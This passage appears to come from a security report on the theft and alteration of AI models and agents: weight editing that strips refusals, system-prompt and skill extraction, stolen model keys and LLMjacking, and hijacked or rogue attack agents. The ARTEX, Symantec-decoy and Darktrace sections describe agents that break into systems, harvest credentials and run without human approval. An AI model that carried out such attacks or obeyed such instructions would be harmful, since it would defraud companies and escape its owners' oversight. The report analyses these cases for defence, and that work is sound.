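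The figures for edited weights favour the attacker because the researchers counted a request as successful if any of 96 variants of the edit worked. When they chose a single variant in advance, SEAM's rates were 58% on BeaverTails, 84% on AdvBench and 8% on HarmBench. With ten variants, which an attacker with a private copy could easily try, the rates rose to 70%, 96% and 93%.

Kuo and colleagues also built a defence that simulates weight editing during training. Combined with TAR on the same Llama model, it lowered the success rate of weight editing from 99% to 67% and of fine-tuning from about 77% to 43%. But a model that answers 43% of harmful requests is still of considerable use to an attacker.

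### Encrypting or locking the weights

A developer can also make the weights file useless without a key while leaving the model's behaviour unchanged. Ordinary encryption protects only stored weights, so it fails if the thief also takes the key or reads the weights from memory while the model is running.

Like confidential computing, hardware locking ties the model to approved chips, so a copy on the thief's own machines should not work. Casper and colleagues doubt that this is practical for open-weight models, because every user would need specialised hardware. That objection is weaker when a developer wants to prevent theft of a model it hosts itself, because it can choose the chips. The lock's security then depends on how well those chips protect the key and the decrypted weights.

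Homomorphic encryption would avoid decryption, because it lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result. A developer could distribute an encrypted model and be the only one able to encrypt requests for it, so anyone with a copy would still need the developer to encrypt their requests. But Casper and colleagues report that existing systems are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion, thousands of times more.

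A developer could instead keep part of the model on a separate server, so that a thief who broke into only one server would get an incomplete copy. This slows the model down because the parts have to exchange data constantly. Attackers can also rebuild small missing parts fairly easily, and researchers don't yet know how much of a large model a developer would have to keep separate to prevent this.

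All these locks fail once somebody obtains a decrypted or complete copy. The thief, and anyone the thief shares the copy with, can then remove the model's refusals as easily as if the lock had never existed. Locks are therefore a good addition to filtering and tamper-resistant training, which still offer whatever protection they have after the key is lost.

### How to measure tamper resistance

It means little to call a model tamper-resistant without specifying the attacker. A useful test states what data the attacker has, how much computing they can afford and which methods they may use. It then reports what it cost to restore the harmful ability. For a harmfulness level h and a minimum level of general ability u, the result is

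C(h, u) = the cost of the cheapest tested attack that reaches h and keeps at least u.

The defence's contribution is this cost minus the cost of getting the same result on an undefended model. C is an upper limit on the thief's cost, since a thief may find a cheaper method than any the testers tried. SEAM might look expensive to defeat in a test that allows only fine-tuning and very cheap to defeat in one that also allows weight editing.

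The condition on general ability prevents testers from counting broken models as dangerous. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B without this condition, they got a model that no longer refused, but its exam score had fallen from 59% to 18%, so it probably couldn't have helped anyone much.

Measuring repeatedly during an attack also gives more information than a single pass-or-fail result. Zloczower and colleagues took 21 measurements in each run and plotted harmfulness and ability against the amount of training. In one run on Llama-2 with a defence called Vaccine, harmfulness rose from 0.013 at the start to 0.393 at the end, so a tester who stopped early could have passed the defence. The model's general ability improved over the same period, from 0.451 to 0.537.

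The number of training steps is a poor measure of an attack's cost, because steps vary in size and are often cheap. The attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $170 at $5 per chip per hour. The researchers acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

Data may be a much larger expense. The WMDP exams and their accompanying text collections, which also cover other fields, cost more than $200,000 to create. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that gathering good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, though nobody has measured how good the material has to be. Evaluators who give the attacker a ready-made dataset should therefore state what it would cost to assemble. Otherwise, a filter that forces an attacker to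 do months of expert work could look no better than one that adds an afternoon of computing.

### Whether added cost is enough

Some evidence suggests that even imperfect defences deter weak attackers. Hossain and colleagues tried a limited attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After they tuned a defence called Booster for this attack, it lowered the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 in every case. Model size is another obstacle. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, argues that fine-tuning the largest models takes so much computing power and skill that the risk lies mainly with well-resourced attackers.

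But only one capable person has to succeed. Tse and colleagues also point out that someone can remove a model's safeguards and then share it with many people who could not have removed them themselves. If the tampering cost $50,000 and 1,000 people downloaded the result, the cost would be $50 per person. The thousands of altered models already on Hugging Face show that people are willing to do this work and give away the result.

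The argument about sharing seems stronger for a stolen frontier model. RAND's OC3 attackers have up to $1 million per operation, so those who can break into a developer's servers can probably also afford to tamper with the weights. A leak like LLaMA's may require little skill, but once the weights are public, somebody else can tamper with them. Cost alone would mainly stop a person with few resources who came across a copy and kept it private.

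Delaying a thief can still help, because a stolen model loses its lead as public models improve. If a thief with a six-month lead needs two months to gather the biology data that the developer filtered out, the lead in that field shrinks to four months, and defenders have those two months to prepare. Removing refusals may take only hours, so a developer planning for theft should assume that the stolen copy will comply with any request and ask what knowledge it would still lack.

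## What a copy of the configuration reveals

An agent's configuration is much smaller than its weights and usually much less well guarded. In February 2026 the cybersecurity company Hudson Rock reported that malware had copied one person's OpenClaw files from an infected computer, including the agent's instructions and memory. The malware was an infostealer, a program that searches a computer for passwords and other valuable files and sends them to its operator. Hudson Rock's technology chief, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News (2026) that it was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer active since late 2018.

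This malware collected files with certain extensions and folders with certain names, and was not designed to attack agents. Hudson Rock gives the name of OpenClaw's folder as an example, so somebody may have added it to the list, but the malware had no module for interpreting an agent's files. Hudson Rock expects criminals to write such modules soon, as they already have for Chrome and Telegram.

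### What each file tells an attacker

The file openclaw.json holds connection settings. In this case it contained the user's email address, the location of the agent's working folder, and a gateway token, which programs present when they connect to the agent. The thief learned whose agent it was and where it kept its work. The file device.json holds a pair of cryptographic keys that identify the user's device to the rest of OpenClaw. This file reveals little. The token and the private key are credentials, which matter mainly for what they let a thief do.

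The file soul.md describes the agent's character and limits. In this case, it included an instruction to be "bold with internal actions" such as reading, organising and learning. An attacker could infer that the agent goes through its user's material without asking first.

The malware also took memory files, which Hudson Rock says include AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md. Hudson Rock thinks these files probably contained daily logs, private messages and calendar events, but it inferred this from soul.md and did not publish the files' contents. If it is right, their theft may do the user the most lasting harm, because the user can replace a stolen token but can't make exposed messages private again.

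Hudson Rock, whose business is tracking such malware, had its own AI system assess the files and concluded that an attacker could combine them to take over the victim's whole digital identity. It does not report that the thief used the files.

### What the thief gains

A copied configuration shows an attacker which tools and data the agent can use. At the online shop, the tool definitions would show that the agent can look up orders, send email from the shop's address and pay refunds, and perhaps which outside companies provide these services. The skills and memory would show where the text that customers write ends up. If the agent stores notes about customers, the attacker would learn that a message sent today may reach the model again next month. An attacker without the files has to discover all this by questioning the agent, and the shop's logs would record those questions.

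The files also contain the agent's rules, and an attacker who knows the rules can make up a story that fits them. Suppose the shop's system prompt says that a refund for a damaged item needs no human approval if the item cost under 200 dollars, it arrived within the last 30 days, and the customer has had no other refund this year. A dishonest customer who doesn't know this might ask for 250 dollars, or complain about a lamp that arrived months ago, and an employee would review the claim. An attacker who has read the prompt could repeatedly ask for 190 dollars for an order from last week, using a new account each time. Fifty such claims would cost the shop 9,500 dollars, and no employee would notice because the claims would skip review and look honest in the logs.

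If the harness blocks every refund above 200 dollars, an attacker who has read the configuration can only stay just below that limit. If the limit is only a sentence in the prompt, the attacker also learns the exact instruction to talk the model out of. Memory files can also help an attacker deceive people more precisely. A fraudster who has read someone's calendar can write an email that mentions a real meeting with a real colleague.

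Finally, an attacker can use the configuration to build a copy of the agent. A rival could rent the same model, download a harness and install the shop's prompt and skills. The copy would have no access to the shop's money or orders, but it would follow procedures that the shop may have spent months refining. A fraudster could also test false claims on a copy until one works, and the shop would see only that final version.

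### System prompts that leak through the chat

An attacker can often get at least part of the configuration without breaking into anything. The model receives the deployer's instructions and the user's messages through the same channel, so a user may be able to prompt it to repeat the instructions.

Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested how many models can be made to reveal secrets in their system prompts. They gave the same short system prompt to 363 models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. The prompt contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to get each model to disclose the code. An attempt counted as a success only if the exact code appeared in a reply. The test software hid the code from the attacking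 agent, so it couldn't carry the code from one conversation to another.

The code leaked from 296 models, or 82% of the total. The researchers could not test 17 others, some because they produce only sound. Excluding those, the share was 86%. Most of the leaks took little effort. The researchers' first prepared request was enough for 116 models.

The 50 models that did not leak are mostly newer ones from leading developers, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 disclosed the code and GPT-5 did not. But the resistance of these 50 seems real, because in well over 2,000 further conversations, most of them with these models, the attacking agent obtained the code from only one more model.

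The study counts models that failed at least once, so it doesn't show how often any of them would leak. The code was also meaningless, and a model might be more careful with something it recognises as a password or a home address. But the test ignored partial and reworded leaks, even though a reworded version of the shop's refund rule would be just as useful to a fraudster.

Leaks from commercial products suggest that the problem also occurs outside tests. Serpa and colleagues point to public collections of system prompts that outsiders have extracted from more than 30 AI products, including the coding agents Cursor and Devin. They also cite a 2025 study of 14,904 customised versions of ChatGPT, in which 92% were vulnerable to such extraction.

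### Theft of skills

A skill can be worth more to a thief than a system prompt because it is made to be reused. *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Claw Mart, a skill marketplace that reports over 2,000 listings and over $100,000 in creator earnings. That is roughly $50 per listing, so most of these skills are probably not worth much effort to steal, though a company's private procedures could be worth far more.

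The researchers installed ten popular skills in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and tried to make it disclose the full text of one of them. They ran the agent with five models from different developers, using 120 requests of 12 kinds, and sent each request up to three times. The simplest kind of request recovered the complete text in 48% of cases, and the most effective kind in 72%. With the simplest requests, GPT-5 output the exact text 90% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.2 never did. However, a second model that judged the replies estimated that DeepSeek-V3.2 had revealed about 69% of the content.

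These figures come from an agent with no added protection. Adding a short instruction not to disclose the skill lowered exact copying under the simplest requests from 48% to 18%. A more detailed instruction lowered it to zero, though the agent still revealed much of the skill's meaning. A filter on the agent's replies also stopped exact copies, but it missed nearly all leaks of the same content in a different form. A filter on incoming requests caught all 120 attacks and blocked none of 120 harmless requests, but the researchers did not test it against an attacker trying to get around it.

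If a filter stops 98% of independent attempts, a thief who makes 100 of them still has an 87% chance of getting the skill. A provider that notices the repeated attempts can close the account before one succeeds.

The study's main target was a popular public skill, so some models may have seen its text during training. The study is therefore better evidence that agents will disclose a skill's text than of how often they would disclose a private one.

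### How good a copied agent is

Skills don't work equally well on every model. *From Service Access to Capability Theft* (Lyu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether someone could transfer a strong agent's abilities to a weaker one that they ran themselves. The tests covered 20 kinds of task, such as filling in court forms, comparing a PDF with a spreadsheet and analysing financial reports, with 30 versions of each. The victims were four stronger agents, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5. The copies ran on two much smaller open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Google's Gemma 4-31B.

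The victims passed 70 to 80% of the tasks. The table shows how the weaker agents did.

| What the weaker agent had | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma 4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 21% | 15% |
| The victim's skills, unchanged | 31% | 36% |
| Skills rewritten after one observed run | 72–80% | 71–84% |

For the last row, the researchers watched the victim complete one version of each task through its normal interface. A helper model compared that run with the weaker agent's failures and rewrote the skills to spell out the mistakes. The researchers then tested the rewritten skills on the other 29 versions. In five of the eight pairings, the copy did better than the victim.

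One task involved economic tables that give each year once and leave it out of the following quarterly rows. The victim's skill had no instructions for this, but the victim filled in the missing years anyway. The weaker agent assigned figures to the wrong years until the rewritten skill included instructions to carry each year forward and check that every year had four quarters.

In a test on five tasks, the weaker agent passed 43% when the helper model was given only that agent's failures, and 71% when it was also given a successful run by the victim. Rewriting the skills for each task took about an hour and cost roughly $6 in helper-model fees. In another five-task test, the copy's score fell from 79% to 68% when the researchers removed intermediate details from the record that the victim showed its customers.

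Lyu and colleagues chose tasks that the weaker agent had failed even with the victim's skills, so their results probably understate how much stolen skills alone usually help. The 30 versions of each task were also quite similar. The study shows that a thief can easily copy a narrow ability, which is very different from copying everything a strong model can do.

A thief can avoid much of this difficulty by renting a stronger model. In the same study, the victims averaged 76.1% both with their own skills and with versions extracted through the interface. If the online shop rents its model, a rival can rent it too, and the stolen files should work about as well for the rival as for the shop.

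The shop might then want to prove that the rival had copied its prompt. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to an original service and a suspected copy, and measured whether the copy's answers were closer to the original's than those of a service with an unrelated prompt. The method's AUC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.876 when both services used the same model and averaged 0.725 when they used different ones. But a small change of style in the copy's prompt cut the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547 on one test with short answers. The researchers tested only single replies, so it is unclear how well the method would work for agents. A match could support the shop's suspicion, but it is weak proof on its own.

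### The Claude Code source leak

On 31 March 2026 outsiders found that Anthropic had accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. Companies usually scramble private code before distributing it, but according to *Inside Claude Code*, version 2.1.88 included a debugging file that let anyone recover the readable code, about 1,900 files with over 512,000 lines. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed human error and told reporters that no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) notes that this was the second such leak in just over a year and also revealed unreleased features and internal data on model performance.

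Anthropic withdrew the leaked version of its coding agent, but people had already copied the code more than 40,000 times. Varonis' *A Look Inside Claude's Leaked AI Coding Agent* describes a project that used AI to rewrite the code in another programming language, apparently to avoid copyright claims. It also mentions reports of attempts to build versions without guardrails. The refusals trained into Anthropic's hosted models would still apply to those versions.

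The leak had consequences for security within days. The company Adversa AI found a critical vulnerability in Claude Code, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026). In some circumstances, the program did not properly apply users' rules about which commands to block.

### Whether secrecy is a defence

The timing of Adversa's discovery is the best argument in this case for keeping a harness secret. Claude Code had been available for about a year, and readable source code probably made the flaw much easier to find. Hiding an agent's instructions also slows attackers, because a fraudster who doesn't know the shop's refund rules has to guess, and each wrong guess may bring in an employee or get an account banned.

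But secrecy had also let the flaw persist, because few people outside the company could examine the faulty check that users relied on. Notebookcheck's *Claude Code leak* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already written a component that applied the rules correctly but had left it out of the public version. Anthropic appears to have fixed the problem by version 2.1.90, soon after outsiders could read the code.

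OpenAI deliberately publishes parts of the harness for Codex, its coding agent, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* (2026). In eWeek's view, a company that does this is betting that its advantage lies elsewhere, for example in its model, while a company that keeps its harness closed considers it part of the product's value. Keeping the harness closed for that reason is commercially reasonable, but it doesn't make the harness safer.

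Cryptographers have long accepted Auguste Kerckhoffs's argument from the 1880s that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, applies much the same principle to agents. Serpa and colleagues quote its advice that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or serve as a security control. Their own results support this advice, since most models will disclose the prompt, so a deployer can't rely on keeping it hidden.

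Secrecy is still worth having if it takes little effort, because an attacker must then spend time and risk being noticed. It becomes dangerous when the deployer relies on it and leaves out a check that would work without it. The shop can test its design by assuming that its system prompt is already public. Even if the harness enforces the refund limit, a fraudster could still make fifty claims of 190 dollars. The shop could have an employee review a random tenth of the small refunds. A fraudster who knew this rule still couldn't tell which claims the employee would review, and the chance that all fifty would escape review is about 0.5%.

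## Using an agent's stolen keys and exposed servers

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key has to stay secret. An agent's settings usually contain two kinds of keys. A model key gives the agent paid access to the model, and a tool key gives it access to a service or database it works with. The online shop has a model key for the developer's service, and tool keys for its order database, mail service and payment provider.

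A thief with the model key can send requests to the model at the shop's expense. The tool keys let a thief read customers' orders, write to those customers from the shop's address, and pay out the shop's money.

### Acting as the owner without using the agent

Most services accept a valid key from anyone who presents it. According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, NIST has warned that fixed API keys and long-lived tokens don't prove who is using them. If a thief uses the shop's payment key, the provider's log will show a payment by the shop.

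TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft* describes attackers who used companies' keys to enter those companies' cloud accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon replied that AWS had "operated as designed", which is fair because the keys were valid and AWS had no flaw to fix.

A thief who has an agent's keys often doesn't need the agent. MITRE's *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration* warns that keys from an agent's settings may give direct access to sensitive systems outside it. If the harness enforces the shop's 200-dollar refund limit, it checks only the refunds that the model requests. A thief with the payment key can contact the payment provider directly and pay out 5,000 dollars without involving the model or the harness. The limit would stop this only if the provider applied it to the key itself.

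Amazon saw this kind of direct use on one of its decoys, a fake server that recorded what attackers did while posing as a server that gives agents access to tools. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that an attacking AI agent found a tool that supplied cloud keys, tried the keys directly, and carried out 94 actions in under 13 minutes. It mapped the fake company's storage and accounts and tried five ways to get data out. The keys and data were fake. Amazon has moderate confidence that no human was steering the agent.

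The harm from a stolen key depends on how much it gives access to. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* describes a case that the internet company Cloudflare investigated, in which attackers had a token for a whole account. The token worked from any location and had no limit on the number of requests. Investigators counted about 400 requests to copy databases within an hour, though Cloudflare did not confirm that any succeeded.

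### Keys that pay for a model and open data

Truffle Security found 2,863 working Google keys on public websites. The News International's *Thousands of Google accounts could be misused by hackers* explains that companies used these keys to identify their projects for billing and basic services. When a company switched on Google's Gemini models for a project, the project's existing keys also gave access to Gemini. Anyone who copied such a key could run up charges and might also be able to read files the company had uploaded. Google says it has since taken measures to detect and block leaked keys.

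A key to a company's cloud account can be even more useful to an attacker, because it may let them access data, use computers and buy model access. Sysdig, a cloud security company, investigated an intruder who found such keys in publicly readable storage. The intruder gained control of 19 identities in the victim's AWS account, used AI models at the victim's expense and rented chips for training.

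Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled a similar case that began when a developer accidentally exposed an access token. According to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, the thief entered the company's cloud account, switched on Gemini and searched database tables for more keys. The thief then built an AI system that used the company's data, and requested a larger chip quota to run it.

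Thieves also collect keys to AI providers together with keys to other services. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes an attacker who had more than 30,000 settings files in online storage in April 2026. Keys to AI providers were the largest category of stolen credentials, but the attacker also took keys to cloud services, payment platforms, databases and messaging systems.

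### LLMjacking and its market

Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking for the use of models through stolen credentials, and also applies it to the use of models that their owners have left exposed. The first documented attacks date from mid-2024. LLMjacking resembles cryptojacking, in which criminals use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, but the costs build up much faster.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) covers the market for this access. Biometric Update reports that Google saw more buyers and sellers of AI accounts during 2026, and that the average advertised price more than doubled. ITmedia adds that demand centred on Claude, Gemini, and the coding agents Cursor Pro and Devin. Attackers want capable models for their own operations, but cost is a major obstacle.

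Google also found a server that attackers had left open to the internet. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen* reports that software on it managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets in real time, including keys to cloud and AI services. The number of victims may be much smaller, since one settings file can contain many secrets. Hudson Rock's prediction that infostealers would target agents has also partly come true. ITmedia names two infostealers that now search developers' computers for AI tools' settings files, which often contain keys in plain text.

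Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) followed in November and reported that Mandiant had responded to several incidents that year, in finance, retail, technology and transport. Some victims faced bills of up to 1 million dollars. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes how one group of criminals breaks into companies and another runs "LLM Mixers", services that pool stolen access and sell it to subscribers.

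One of these services, Jet Night, charges about 60 dollars a month for unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs 100 to 250 dollars. Google infers from the price that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. Other evidence supports this. A supplier of stolen keys to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly a million dollars. Victims can lose far more than the criminals earn, since Jet Night would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in a million dollars.

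Jet Night has told its customers about several outages, which probably happened because victims discovered the thefts and cancelled their keys. A reseller therefore needs a steady supply of new keys.

The cheap access that Jet Night sells is part of a larger grey market that includes transfer stations, the relays that Chinese companies allegedly used for distillation. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes the growth of these stations to high model prices and regional restrictions. Some buyers may simply want a model that is too expensive or unavailable where they live. Unit 42 also warns that a victim who is billed periodically may not discover a theft until the thief has run up an enormous amount of usage.

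### METR's stolen model key

The most informative account of a single theft comes from METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which had a model key stolen in March 2026. One of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server and controlling them through a web application that should have required a login. The researcher had built the application with AI, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login, leaving the system open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the system and got one of the agents to reveal its model key.

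The attacker used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits. METR lost no money because the model's developer had given it the credits for free. The developer presumably bore the cost of the computing.

The free credits also helped hide the theft, because METR had no bill that could alert it. At the time, METR also couldn't set a spending limit on the key. Its staff often run very large tests and were used to error messages about usage limits, many of them spurious. METR's internal dashboard didn't show everyone when requests were hitting those limits.

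The stolen key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attacker reached no sensitive information. METR keeps stricter control over keys to unreleased models and to models without their usual safeguards. The theft of one of those keys could have been much more harmful than a large bill, because it would have given the thief abilities that ordinary customers can't buy.

Hackers targeted METR again in May 2026. They used agents to search for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up their logins. METR had received a tip that the hackers seemed to want money and might be looking for access to frontier models. It found no sign that they obtained non-public data.

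### Exposed servers and Symantec's decoy

An attacker doesn't need a key if the owner has left the model's server open. Ollama, a popular program for hosting open-weight models, requires no password by default. In early 2026 the security company SentinelLabs and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,000 publicly reachable Ollama servers in 130 countries. According to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026), about half could take actions as well as generate text.

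An intruder who gains access to a server that hosts an open-weight model can use its computing power for free. A gateway, which is software that passes requests on to hosted models, may hold keys to a company's accounts with several providers.

The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model. An attack agent that connected to it in the summer of 2026 sent its own full instructions and about 74 tool definitions, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. The attackers exposed this configuration because any harness sends its agent's configuration to whoever runs the model.

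The instructions told the model to find new targets, break into them, steal databases and credentials, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. It was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The model would plan the attack, while the attackers' own tools would scan other systems and break into them. Some of those tools looked for more leaked keys and open AI servers. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that Symantec concluded the operation was meant to sustain itself, with each break-in able to pay for the next.

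Using a stranger's model lets the attackers avoid the cost and any bans, and hide their identity. The model can still refuse their requests, and part of the captured text was an attempt to stop a commercial model from refusing.

The capture is strong evidence of what the attackers intended, but it doesn't show that their agent could do it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports that the decoy ran none of the tools. Symantec doesn't say how many victims there were. Its decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most were scans, attempts to use stolen keys or searches for settings files, and one attacker can use many addresses.

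Another security company, Zenity Labs, recorded similar activity between March and May 2026. Infobae reports that Zenity's sensors detected three operators taking control of exposed AI servers, and that one of them directed an attack tool at a live French auction site. This makes it less likely that what Symantec found was an isolated experiment.

### The ARTEX campaign

ARTEX is an open-source program that uses AI agents to test computer systems for weaknesses. A planning agent divides an objective into tasks, and other agents carry them out with security tools. Its developer released it in July 2026 for legitimate testing, but criminals and spies soon adopted it. ARTEX doesn't include a model, so its users have to supply one and pay for it.

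In November 2026 CJ Moses of Amazon reported that the company's decoys had captured requests from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. The requests included the agents' operating memory, which recorded the attacks they were working on. The most prominent campaign was a large theft of model keys that used stolen keys to pay for the AI that searched for more.

Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a cycle in which agents looked for AI applications that were open to the internet, extracted their keys, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. Operators told the agents to grade each credential by what it could access and to focus on businesses' live systems. Columbus Post adds that the attackers preferred gateways because a single gateway could hold keys to many accounts.

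Amazon directly observed the requests sent to its decoys, including their text. The decoys imitated services that give access to language models, so the requests are some evidence that the agents were trying to run on other people's AI. But the account of what happened elsewhere rests on the agents' own records, which name hundreds of targets and describe keys the agents had supposedly stolen and tested. Amazon could not verify every outcome and warned that the attackers had not necessarily breached every target listed.

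The general pattern in the agent's notes is quite believable. The operators had little reason to record false successes, since they depended on the notes to run the campaign and probably didn't expect Amazon to read them. Any count of victims or stolen keys based on the notes would be much less reliable, because an agent can make mistakes, such as misreading a reply and recording a useless key as a working one.

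Amazon has moderate confidence that several separate groups linked to China were responsible. It bases this on the language of the instructions, the time-zone settings, the choice of targets and the tools. Some instructions also told the agents to avoid targets in mainland China.

The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. Cybernews points out that the alert summarises 11 earlier reports and describes no new incidents, so it adds little independent support. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, the alert states that attackers' ARTEX installations mostly used Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek that showed no noticeable guardrails against such work. Many attackers could probably afford these models themselves, which makes stolen keys somewhat less important. Stolen keys matter most to attackers who want a more expensive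 model or need to run a great many agents.

### Turning a company's own agent against it

The ARTEX operators used stolen keys to run their own agents, but an attacker could also take over an agent a company already uses. MITRE's *AI Agent* lists this as a way to send commands into a victim's network, because agents can often run programs and connect to the internet.

The security company Darktrace tested such an attack with Claude Code in a laboratory in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* reports that the test assumed the attacker had already broken into a developer's computer and taken the Claude credentials stored there. The researchers gave the agent nine jobs on a simulated company network. It explored the network, found a password and the account it belonged to, and copied a 1-gigabyte file to where the attacker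 could collect it.

The commands, the results and the stolen file all passed through Anthropic's platform, which Claude Code contacts during normal work. Darktrace's researchers did not exploit a software flaw, and the model did not refuse any of the jobs. Darktrace tested the technique only on Anthropic's platform and has not seen anyone use it in a real attack.

The assumed break-in already gave the attacker extensive access. Someone who controls a developer's computer could steal files with ordinary malware, so using the agent mainly helps the attacker hide the theft. A company that looks only for unknown programs or suspicious destinations would have seen an approved agent contacting an approved service.

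Tim Bazalgette, Darktrace's chief AI officer, advises companies to compare an agent's behaviour with its usual behaviour. Unusual commands or an unusual amount of outgoing data could reveal the attack. Darktrace has a commercial interest in the advice because it sells software that looks for abnormal behaviour, but the test supports the advice.

In Darktrace's test, the standard model key gave access to storage on the platform as well as replies from the model, while a different kind of login could not reach the storage. A deployer that treats its model key as a billing matter may overlook this access. Bazalgette recommends protecting such keys as carefully as those to a company's live systems.

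### How the evidence compares with that on weight theft

The LLaMA and Mistral leaks are almost the only public evidence of stolen weights from leading models. There are many recent cases of stolen keys, known from victims, investigators and decoy systems. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports 35,000 attack sessions against exposed AI systems in a single campaign between December 2025 and January 2026. Clubic reports that Amazon's decoys recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI tools in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third.

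These are counts of attempts, most of which may have failed. They show that an exposed server is very likely to attract attackers, but not how likely the shop is to lose a key. The incidents Mandiant handled are better evidence of actual losses, though victims who call in a specialist are probably among the worst affected.

The public record may overstate how much more common key theft is than weight theft, because owners can notice misused keys more easily than misused weights. IT-Administrator reports several cases in which extortionists threatened to publish stolen models, prompts and research data. Some weight thefts may therefore go unreported, although an extortionist can also threaten to publish a model they don't have.

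Many of the reports come from companies that sell security products, including Google, Symantec and Darktrace. They see attacks that few others can, but they also have a commercial reason to publicise the most alarming ones. METR's report is especially credible because METR had no product to sell and described its own mistakes. However, its loss is a poor guide to what an ordinary business would lose, because few businesses have a model key with no bill and no spending limit.

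## Altering the settings, memory or weights of a running agent

Altering a running agent can be worse than copying it, because the altered agent keeps its owner's keys, customers still trust it, and its requests still come from the usual server. Replacing an online shop's payment key locks out a thief who copied the key, but if an attacker has altered the shop's agent, the shop will give the new key to that agent. The altered agent also does the attacker's work during ordinary conversations, so the attacker doesn't have to be present.

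An attacker's change to the configuration files lasts until somebody finds it. MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* notes that altered files persist beyond any single agent and affect every agent that shares them. If the shop runs ten support agents from one set of files, a single edit changes all ten.

### What an attacker can change

Standing instructions are easy to alter because they are ordinary text. An intruder could add a line to the shop's system prompt telling the agent to approve every refund for one email address. This only works if the model complies, and it might refuse an obviously dishonest instruction.

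The harness enforces permission settings, so they don't depend on the model's judgement. In February 2026 a researcher found a flaw in OpenClaw that let an attacker rewrite the agent's configuration after the user clicked a malicious link. According to MITRE (2026), the attacker could then turn off user confirmation for actions and run commands directly on the user's machine.

An attacker can also change what the agent connects to. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker redirect all the agent's traffic, including its login tokens, to their own server by changing one address in a project's settings. Criminals have made similar changes in real attacks. SANDWORM_MODE, a worm (a program that spreads itself between computers), appeared in February 2026. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* reports that it added a rogue tool server to the settings of Claude Desktop,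 Cursor, VSCode and Windsurf, all programs with AI assistants. The worm also collected keys to nine AI providers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools*.

According to the security company Tenable, two other worms, Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, search for coding agents' settings files and add a command that runs at the start of every session. Phoenix Security's *Miasma. The Worm That Lives Inside Your AI Tools* explains that reinstalling the agent doesn't help, because the old settings file stays in place and the worm runs again in the first new session.

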